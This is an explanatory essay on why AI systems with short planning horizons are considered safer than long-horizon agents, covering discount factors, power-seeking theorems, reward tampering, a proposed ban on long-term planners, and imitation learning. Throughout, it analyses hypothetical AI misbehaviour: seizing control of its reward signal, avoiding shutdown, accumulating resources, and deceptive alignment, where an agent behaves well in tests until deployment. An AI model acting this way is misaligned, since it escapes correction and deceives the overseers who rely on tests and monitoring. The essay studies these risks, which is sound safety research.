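# Why short-horizon AI systems are considered lower risk than long-horizon agents

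## What counts as a short or a long horizon?

An AI system's *horizon* is how far into the future consequences count when the system chooses its actions or when training reinforces them. Many researchers who study AI risk think a system built to get immediate results is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one built to bring about outcomes far in the future. They argue that a system that gains nothing from the future has little reason to gather power, deceive its overseers or resist shutdown.

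Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, single out reinforcement learning (RL) agents that plan over long horizons as a particular danger. RL is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The paper proposes forbidding developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, are far less worried about AI escaping human control, partly because they expect most of its usefulness to come from systems with only short-term goals. Both papers distinguish short from long horizons despite disagreeing about the danger, but the distinction is less sharp than either makes it sound.

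### Three systems, step by step

When someone searches for "yarn for sale", the search engine has to pick an ad. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Google uses for this. For each pairing of a query with an ad, the model outputs one number, the estimated probability that the user will click. In the paper's example, one yarn shop's ad gets 15.3% and a rival's gets 10.4%.

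An auction then scores each ad by multiplying its estimate by the advertiser's bid, and shows the ad with the highest score. Under the standard rules in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024), the winner pays only if the user clicks, and the price is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's click probability. Suppose the first shop bids $1.00 per click and the second bids $1.60. The scores are 0.153 and 0.166, so the second shop wins despite its lower click rate, and a click costs it about $1.47.

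The user now clicks or doesn't, and the model is trained on that outcome. The penalty is −log p after a click and −log(1−p) after no click, where p is the estimate. For the second shop's ad, a click gives a penalty of 2.26 and no click a penalty of 0.11. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make these penalties smaller, then moves on to the next example. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the user regretted the purchase or came back a month later. Some ad systems have a slightly longer horizon. *Field-aware Factorization Machines in a Real-world Online Advertising System* (2017) describes one that multiplies the probability of a click by the probability of a sale given a click, which extends the horizon from the click to the sale.

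A language model in its basic form learns in a similar way. The training procedure shows it text that a person wrote, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or word fragment). The penalty is again the negative logarithm of a probability, this time the one the model gave to the token the person actually used. If the text runs "she put the kettle on" and the model gave "on" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.11. The text existed before training began, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next.

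By contrast, some agents learn by RL from the result of a long task. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a large program. The agent reads files, edits some of them, runs the program and edits again, perhaps for several hundred steps. A grader then returns a 1 if the program passes its tests or a 0 if it fails. Training raises the probability of the actions that occurred in successful runs, including early ones that had no visible payoff at the time. Barak and Edelman give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by RL with victory as the reward. It can sacrifice its queen, which is bad in the short term, if that helps it win the game.

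### Putting a number on the horizon

RL theory expresses the horizon through the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. If an agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, its *discounted return* is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Each step into the future shrinks a reward's weight by a factor of γ. With γ = 0, every term after r₀ vanishes, so the agent maximises only its immediate reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls such an agent "completely myopic".

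For γ below 1, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough *effective horizon*: 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming a probability of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to an expected life of about 20 steps. That is two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second and nearly three weeks if each step takes a day, so the length of the horizon in time depends on the length of a step as well as on γ.

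Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, that horizon is roughly 100 steps, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen share ε of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, that is 459 steps.

A fixed ending also limits the horizon. When the length of a task is known in advance, designers can set γ = 1, so that a reward at the end counts in full for every action that led to it. With γ = 0.99, the programming agent's final reward after 500 steps would count for less than 1% of its full value for the first action. The training horizon is still finite when γ = 1, because the return includes no rewards after the task ends.

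Lengthening a short horizon by raising γ can lead an agent to pursue a delayed gain without giving enough weight to the loss that follows, and raising γ further can lead it to avoid both. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent gives the 50 too little weight to choose the right branch. Above it, the agent gives the later loss enough weight to stay on the left. Within the range, the agent takes the 50 and then incurs the loss.

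### Learning from immediate reward only

The ad selector is close to a standard mathematical model called the *contextual bandit*. In each round, the learner observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient's history and symptoms and selects a treatment. In advertising, the context is the page or query, the action is the choice of ad and the reward is the click.

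The defining condition is that the next context depends neither on the previous context nor on the learner's action, which Murphy writes as p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ) = p(wₜ). The doctor's choice affects how this patient fares but not who walks in next. Full RL drops this condition, so an action affects both the reward and the next state, as *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022) explains. If the same patient keeps returning and earlier treatments have affected their health, the doctor faces a full RL problem.

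This makes a contextual bandit look like an RL agent with γ = 0, since both maximize immediate reward, but they differ in a way that matters for safety. Setting γ = 0 gives any later effects no weight, while the bandit model assumes that there are none. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explicitly assumes that the process that generates contexts is fixed. Engineers who treat ad selection as a bandit problem are in effect assuming that today's ads don't change tomorrow's users, which is doubtful for people who see ads every day. They may not notice the assumption, since, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), bandit problems are so common in practice that most applications don't even use the name.

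Bandit learners aren't perfectly short-sighted either. Most aim to maximise total reward over many rounds, so it can be worth giving up a likely click now to show an untested ad and learn its click rate. This gives the learner information but, at least in the model, no influence over later users.

### Training, goals and tasks

Textbook theory defines an agent as whatever maximises the return, so its goals extend exactly as far as the return does. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because training determines which behaviour gets reinforced, but the resulting network may pursue something else. People use "horizon" for at least three quantities here, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

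*Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that might feign good behaviour during training, defines the *training horizon* as the period after an action in which its consequences can affect the updates to the model. If training runs from January to July, the horizon is at most six months, and it may be much shorter. Carlsmith warns against assuming that it matches whatever unit the developers call an "episode". For example, a language model trained to predict the next word has a horizon longer than one word. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the internal computation at one word feeds into the predictions of later words, so training also rewards computation that helps with those later words. This is a modest kind of foresight, since the text itself stays fixed.

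The *goal horizon* is the time between a system's actions and the outcomes it chooses them to achieve. The concept hardly applies to an ad selector, because the model outputs a probability and the auction chooses the ad. For a more capable system, the goal horizon may matter more than anything else, and it can exceed the training horizon. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time", which might score just as well during those ten minutes. He cites humans as a precedent, since some people care about effects a trillion years away even though evolution never selected anyone for such effects.

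Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". That is true by definition if "short-term" describes the goals, but the gold-coin case shows that it doesn't follow if the term describes the training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that give no weight to the future, also separates myopic training from myopic cognition, and concedes that nobody has defined myopic cognition precisely. It adds that a system's behaviour can't show whether its cognition is myopic, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal.

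The *task horizon* is the length of the work a system can complete, which researchers often express as the time a skilled person would need for it. It can be long even when the training horizon is short. For example, a model trained only to predict the next word of human text can write a ten-year plan for a company, because people have written many such plans and it has learned to imitate them. Carlsmith extends the point to an AI that pursues only the reward for its immediate output. In this example, the AI's owner wants to earn a billion dollars legally by the end of next year and asks for one step at a time. If the owner can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn its immediate reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to that goal.

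A long task doesn't require a long goal horizon either. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agent Design Space*, describes a traveller that may need any number of steps to reach its destination but plans the trip without considering what it will do on arrival. Similarly, a programming agent could work for six hours and give no weight to anything after the final test. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, specifies an agent that acts forever but at every step plans only N steps ahead, so it never starts an investment whose benefits take longer than N steps to arrive.

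Barak and Edelman's usage shows how easy it is to mix these meanings. They say architects and software developers have short-term goals, even though a bridge takes years to design, because a client can judge the finished design on its merits. They say company leaders have long-term goals because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until it has played out. The distinction is sensible, but it is based on how soon someone can evaluate the work, so a good deal of AI work that takes months would count as short-term.

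### What else separates an ad selector from an agent

Systems with long horizons also tend to have a wider range of possible actions, more general capability and more autonomy, meaning they can act without a person checking each step.

| System | Training horizon | Possible actions | General capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad selector | One click | Choose from a list of eligible ads | Click estimates only | Runs unattended, on one fixed decision |
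| Next-word predictor | The next word, plus some preparation for later ones | Any text | Broad | None until someone connects the text to tools |
| AlphaZero | One game | Legal moves | Very strong at its games, none elsewhere | Plays alone, inside the game |
| Programming agent | One task | Whatever its computer access permits | Broad | Many steps between human checks |

Autonomy is the property most easily mistaken for horizon. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines agentic systems as those that pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, without mentioning time. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University policy centre, likewise uses the complexity of the goals and environment, independent planning, and direct action as criteria. An agent could meet most of these criteria even if each of its goals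 lasted only a minute.

The ad selector ranks near the bottom in every column of the table. Google's version scores ads for billions of queries a day. If no such system has ever fought its operators for control, its short horizon is one possible explanation. A simpler one is that choosing between two yarn shops gives it no means of doing so, and its safety record fits both explanations equally well. Similarly, AlphaZero plans for a distant victory and poses no threat, but nobody cites it as proof that long horizons are safe, because it can only move pieces on a board. Cohen and colleagues account for this by limiting their proposal to long-term planners above some level of capability.

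To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would ideally compare systems that match in actions, capability and autonomy and differ only in their training horizon. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), suggests a similar experiment, in which researchers train models on episodes of different lengths and observe how far into the future the models' concerns extend. He acknowledges that this is difficult because the experimenter probably has to know a model's goal beforehand.

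## Why would a long horizon give a system reasons to seek control?

Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek such things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. His *instrumental convergence thesis*, quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), holds that certain things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

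Several separate claims have to hold before this becomes a reason to fear a particular system:

1. The system chooses actions for their consequences. For example, an AI that runs an online shop does whatever it expects to raise the shop's profits.
2. Resources and continued operation would help it. More money and more computers would raise profits, and the AI can't raise them at all after someone switches it off.
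3. The system can work this out, and it has some means of gaining resources or preventing a shutdown.
4. Nothing else that the system values outweighs the gain.
5. The system cares about consequences far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it.

One explicit condition in Carlsmith's account of power-seeking is that the AI cares about outcomes far enough in the future for the power it gains to be useful. An AI with a short horizon is supposed to fail this condition. For example, an AI that cares only about the next sale has no use for a warehouse that opens next year.

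Instrumental convergence is also part of a larger argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Carlsmith's version, which covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, a catastrophe from which it can't recover. Instrumental convergence supports the middle steps, since it suggests that agents with the wrong goals will seek power and that it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve.

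### When does control pay?

A small calculation shows how the horizon enters. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for ordinary behaviour. It could instead spend k steps gaining control of something valuable, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 2 per step for ever. The discounted returns are

Ordinary behaviour: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

Seeking control: 2γᵏ + 2γᵏ⁺¹ + … = 2γᵏ/(1−γ)

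The denominators are the same, so control pays only if 2γᵏ is greater than 1.

| Steps needed to gain control (k) | Control pays if γ exceeds | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 0.933 | about 15 steps |
| 100 | 0.993 | about 145 steps |

An agent with γ = 0 would never give up a reward of 1 now for control that takes even one step to acquire, however large the eventual reward, because it gives future rewards no weight. The same logic applies to sacrifices unrelated to power. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an agent that imitates a person and gives the future no weight. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier, for instance by handing the person a simple plan whose execution would be easy to predict.

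The calculation also shows that no discount factor above 0 is safe in itself. An agent with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps. If gaining control takes 100 steps, the attempt is worth about 1% as much to the agent as ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't try. If gaining control takes 10 steps, the attempt is worth about 20% more than ordinary behaviour. The agent could move from the first case to the second with the same objective if it became more capable or someone gave it an administrator's password. A system that can gain control faster therefore needs a shorter horizon to be safe.

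The threshold also depends on how much the agent would gain. If control multiplied its earnings by 1,000 instead of 2, the threshold for a 100-step attempt would fall from 0.993 to 0.933. A risk of failure raises the threshold. If half of all attempts failed and left the agent with nothing, doubling its earnings would no longer justify an attempt at any γ below 1.

A fixed ending gives similar results. Suppose the programming agent from the previous section has a task of 500 steps, with γ = 1, and for simplicity earns its reward step by step. Ordinary behaviour earns 500, while seeking control earns 2 × (500 − k), where k is the number of steps needed to gain control. Seeking control therefore earns more reward if it takes fewer than 250 steps, so the fixed ending removes the incentive only for slower plans.

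If a single action immediately brings both control and a higher reward, then k = 0, and even an agent with γ = 0 will take it. A short horizon removes the reason to seek control for the sake of later reward, but it gives the agent no reason to turn down control that brings immediate reward.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

The example assumes that control doubles the agent's reward. Turner and colleagues ask how often an assumption like this holds. They study *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher return. They fix the layout of states, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the possible reward functions.

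It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Formally,

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best return the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the one reward the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

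Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of that one state. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

Turner and colleagues count reward functions by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling it in every possible way. A simpler layout than theirs shows why the count depends on the discount factor. In it, an agent can enter a shutdown state or a corridor. The corridor leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the shutdown state, the corridor and the two rooms in 24 ways.

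With γ = 0, the agent compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it chooses shutdown in half of the arrangements. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future ignores the corridor, which it only passes through, and compares the shutdown state with the better of the two rooms. It therefore chooses shutdown in a third of the arrangements. If the corridor led to 100 rooms, this agent would choose shutdown in one arrangement out of 101, while the agent with γ = 0 would still choose it in half.

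The paper proves general versions of this. Some of its theorems hold for every discount factor, but they require a strict symmetry in which one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything the other branch offers. The theorems that fit more realistic environments concern the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, where policies are judged by their average reward. There, optimal policies tend to go where more long-run outcomes are available, so they tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

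The results are much more limited for discount factors between the extremes. An action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but the paper doesn't specify how close or establish whether such an action is then optimal. Its best-known warning, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, is a conjecture.

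Low values of γ also leave an incentive to gain power in some senses. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, meaning a better choice of rewards at the next step. This resembles the case where k = 0. A myopic agent might take options that give immediate reward, but it wouldn't give up reward to have more options later.

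Two later works reach similar conclusions using different arguments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and finds the same tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures, as long as changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them from one outcome to another.

Thornley (2025) explains why an agent is unlikely to be indifferent about when it shuts down. If an agent has no preference between a short course of operation and a long one, then under the conditions of the theorems he discusses, even a slight improvement to the long course will make the agent prefer it, so indifference is rare. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 would remain indifferent if the improvement came after the next step, because it gives no weight to anything that late.

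### Does useful power lead to catastrophic power?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks these results fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe needs. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To establish the third claim, someone has to show that AI systems will lack any comparable restraint.

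Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that an agent would want to rule. An agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to rule, and it can have a lot of POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense while using it to save whales. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have a reason to leave humans in charge of their own affairs. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

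Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. In his "Dreamland" example, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the corridor example, replacing shutdown with 1,000 sheep-counting rooms would reverse the result. So either designers can easily fix the danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting rooms as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

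Thorstad's last objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. He imagines valuing helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Nor is he likely to harm her just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Similarly, most shuffled reward functions may favour avoiding shutdown, but that matters only if training could easily have produced them.

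This last objection seems right. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they usually try to specify a good one. But the objection doesn't show that training will give systems good goals. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even existing language models reproduce many human moral judgments. In his 2026 paper, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and the model refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a direct question is weak evidence about how an agent would behave hundreds of steps into a task that rewards it for the final result.

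The theorems don't cover much of this because they don't model training. They assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy, although Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They also don't establish when an agent that gains POWER takes it from others. A trained network may also pursue something other than its training reward, as in Carlsmith's gold-coin example.

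One argument holds that training on long tasks would nevertheless produce persistent goals. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* reasons that a system can't reliably reach a distant target if every new obstacle sends it off in another direction, so it has to keep finding its way back. This makes it plausible that a system skilled at long tasks will pursue a goal with determination within the task, but that pursuit can still stop when the task does.

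Thorstad's criticism suggests that long-horizon systems may be less dangerous than they look, because caring about the distant future is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of power-seeking. It gives no reason to think that short-horizon systems are more dangerous than they look. If he is right, a short horizon still removes a possible motive for seeking power, but many long-horizon systems would never have acted on that motive.

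### Taking control of the reward

In the previous arguments, power is a means to some other goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that the reward signal itself gives an advanced agent a reason to take control, even when its designers know exactly what they want.

Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an RL agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what produces reward, and everything it has observed fits two hypotheses. Reward might depend on the state of the world or on whatever number the camera reads.

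The agent could test whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on the number the camera sees by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, controlling the camera is a better way to earn reward than improving the world. According to the 2022 paper, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself was the goal. Replacing the magic box that displays the number with a person who presses a button wouldn't help, because the agent still receives the reward through some physical device.

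In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen listed the assumptions behind the conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world. It must act rationally under uncertainty, gathering information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own input could bring high reward. Experimenting with that input must not have large downsides for the agent. Finally, the agent must have some course of action by which it can expect to take over the infrastructure people depend on.

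Given these assumptions, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to seize control of its reward and set it to the maximum. Its main remaining incentive would then be to prevent interruption. The probability of an interruption never reaches zero, and the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy and resources. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

The last part of the argument depends on a long horizon. An agent that already has the maximum reward and gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to protect them. A short horizon therefore removes the reason to spend years making sure nobody takes the card away. The agent could still tamper with its reward, since holding up the card might take only a step or two.

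The paper therefore discusses myopia as a remedy. Cohen's own design, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent in a sealed room with a person. The agent runs in separate episodes, and in each one it pursues only the reward it will receive before that episode ends. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. The room is meant to ensure that, in terms of the earlier calculation, gaining control of anything outside always takes longer than the episode.

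Cohen concedes that a boxed agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency, and his interviewer, Jakub Kraus, doubted that businesses would choose such a constraint without outside pressure. The design also requires a sealed room, because an agent that could send a message out during an episode and benefit before the end would again have an incentive to influence the outside world.

The paper also discusses imitation learning, because a system that copies human behaviour doesn't choose actions by how much reward they bring. The other approaches it considers are risk aversion, learning people's goals from their behaviour, and *quantilization*, which means picking at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. It describes the main concerns about each approach.

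In Cohen's view, using AI systems to supervise the agent wouldn't solve the problem if the supervisors were also RL agents. One capable agent could take control of the whole system and set every supervisor's reward to the maximum. The supervisors would gain nothing by stopping it, and the plan would require little coordination because they would only have to let it happen.

Judgment Misguided's blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) disputes the assumption that the agent seeks reward, arguing that reinforcement learning doesn't require a system to value it. Reward can be only an event that makes the preceding response more likely, in which case the system responds to situations without seeking more reward. The post adds that a system that valued reward might do its job worse, because other sources of reward could distract it.

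That accurately describes many training methods, so Cohen's conclusion doesn't follow merely because developers used RL. His argument applies to agents that model where their reward comes from and plan to get more of it. He expects advanced agents to work this way because an open-minded search for sources of reward performs better in a complicated world. Humans don't clearly fit the pattern. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and he says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. The same uncertainty applies to trained networks, so his conclusion is a serious possibility for a particular kind of agent rather than a forecast for RL in general.

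### The proposal to ban advanced long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen and a different group of co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this reasoning into a policy proposal. They argue that the incentive to deceive people and thwart their control arises for *long-term planning agents* in general, whether or not they learn by RL. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the main example in current research. Cohen said in the interview that some long-term planners would be harmless or even magnificent, but that nobody knows how to build those reliably.

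Cohen and colleagues think that testing can't establish the safety of a sufficiently capable long-term planner. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent might take it, and a fake one works only if the agent doesn't recognise it. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes a simple case in which an agent acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developers will have released it.

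Cohen warns that testing agents with fake opportunities could work for years, and that hundreds of papers could report success with the most advanced agents of the day. None of that evidence would apply to the first agent that could tell the opportunities were fake. Tests would still have some value, because developers can act when an agent fails by trying to escape from a simulation, but a pass wouldn't prove that an agent is safe.

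This argument also depends on the horizon. Behaving well in a test to gain freedom later is an investment, just like spending k steps to gain control. If an agent gives no weight to anything that happens after the test, it has no reason to fake good behavior, so a good result is more informative. However, the horizon that matters is that of the agent's own goals, which testers can't infer directly from its training.

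This is why Cohen and colleagues want to ban such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The plan includes mandatory reporting and production controls. In the interview, Cohen suggested identifying dangerous systems by a list of warning capabilities and by estimates of the computation and training needed to produce them. Systems that fall below a computing threshold or only imitate people could be exempt. He would relax the rules once researchers could show that a design was safe. For other countries, he suggested treaties with compliance checks, or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware.

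The ban is aimed at systems more capable than those in use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, existing systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The article says AI would first have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, among other things, but it also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

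One objection to the ban is that it would stop useful and harmless systems. Cohen accepts this, but he doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary around the dangerous ones and thinks it would be too dangerous for governments to wait until someone does. Thorstad, by contrast, argues that policy concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments about power-seeking aren't strong enough. Cohen fairly complains that many academics avoid the question by calling it speculation or by naming another AI problem that worries them more, but Thorstad does address the argument itself.

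The proposed measurements are also open to question. Cohen himself calls computing thresholds crude. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* argues that these thresholds miss agents whose abilities come mainly from computation during use rather than training, and recommends regulating agents by how autonomously they operate.

The definition doesn't say how long a "long time horizon" is, and the control example suggests that no single cutoff would work for every system, because the safe limit falls as a system becomes able to gain control faster. A rule that exempted every agent with a horizon under a month would offer little protection against one that could gain control in a week. The definition also covers only algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that work over the long term, so it could miss a system whose goals came to extend beyond its training without anyone intending it, like Carlsmith's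 gold-coin collector. Such a system would still have the motive that worries Cohen and colleagues.

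## Why is imitating people thought safer than pursuing outcomes?

An RL agent learns whatever behaviour brings the best results, even if no person would act that way, while an imitation learner learns to do what a person would have done. Michael Cohen, who wants to ban advanced long-term planners, thinks this difference justifies much lighter rules for imitation learners.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from people, so it pushes the system away from such behaviour. An agent that pursues outcomes, however, might earn the highest reward available by taking control.

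Next-word training penalizes a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Any probability the model gives to something people never do reduces the probability left for what they actually do. Giving 1% to such an action raises the average penalty by about 0.01. Training will tend to remove that 1%, but the pressure weakens as the probability shrinks, so the probability may never reach zero.

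Strictly speaking, a model trained this way is a *predictor* because it outputs probabilities. It becomes an *imitator* when someone draws words or actions from those probabilities and uses them.

### Could a goal-seeking process arise inside an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe some process inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that even a system built only to predict could be dangerous. A good predictor has to choose which possibilities to examine. To predict a chess player's next move, for instance, it might examine some lines of play and ignore others. Yudkowsky argued that the process making these choices would have accurate prediction as its goal, and would try to seize humanity's computers because controlling them would help it achieve that goal.

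Cohen and Hutter point out that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which leaves little time for gaining control to help. Their main reply is that, to seize computers, the process would have to model its decisions about attention as able to affect the outside world. All its observations fit a simpler model, in which those decisions affect only the calculation in progress, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. The process may have a detailed model of Earth, which helps it predict people, but a link between its own choices and events on Earth would be an extra assumption that improves none of its predictions.

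This makes the takeover story unlikely, provided the process favours the simplest view that fits its experience and optimises only for the current prediction. If developers later retrain the model on text that its outputs have influenced, a process that optimised for future predictions could gain by making people more predictable.

Yudkowsky made a different objection in 2023. A system that can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan, and the worry is that this planning will identify taking control as the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan rather lazily, so predicting them doesn't require the kind of planning that would use every available resource. They add that a planning routine needs someone to supply a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. In their example, the routine works out which emails and payments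 would get some computers manufactured and returns that plan, but nothing inside the predictor sends the emails, so manufacturing never starts.

Left to itself, a predictor doesn't carry out the plans it writes, but a user can easily change that by connecting it to an email account. The only remaining protection is that the plan is only roughly as good as a person's and serves whatever goal the user or the text provided.

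The most discussed objection is *deceptive alignment*, an idea from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. This could happen with imitation if training produced a network containing an agent with its own goal. The agent would realise that it was in training, work out what a person would do and output exactly that, so that training would not change it. Its record would look the same as an ordinary imitator's until people deployed the system, when it would stop imitating.

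Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and that their examples were RL agents. Cohen and Hutter raise two problems with applying the idea to imitators.

The agent would need to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour), and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world. Imitation training gives it no use for these beliefs. A process that helps predict people only needs information about a single calculation, which ends before the next parameter update.

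The agent would also struggle to survive training. The network must already contain a part that works out what a person would do, and the agent only approves that part's answer every time, a task Cohen and Hutter consider trivial. Each update adjusts the parameters to improve prediction, so training should gradually repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't steer the updates, because doing anything other than approving would reveal it. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of images and the artists on recordings. If developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to recognise artists will decay.

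The second reply is tentative because it depends on the network's design, and it becomes more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters. The pressure to remove the agent could also be weak if it takes up little of the network, since it would then reduce accuracy only slightly. The point about beliefs seems stronger. A deceptive agent needs a goal that extends beyond training, and training on imitation never rewards such a goal. Carlsmith's example of a gold-coin collector shows that a goal can come to extend beyond the training horizon, but that model had a reason to pursue coins in the first place.

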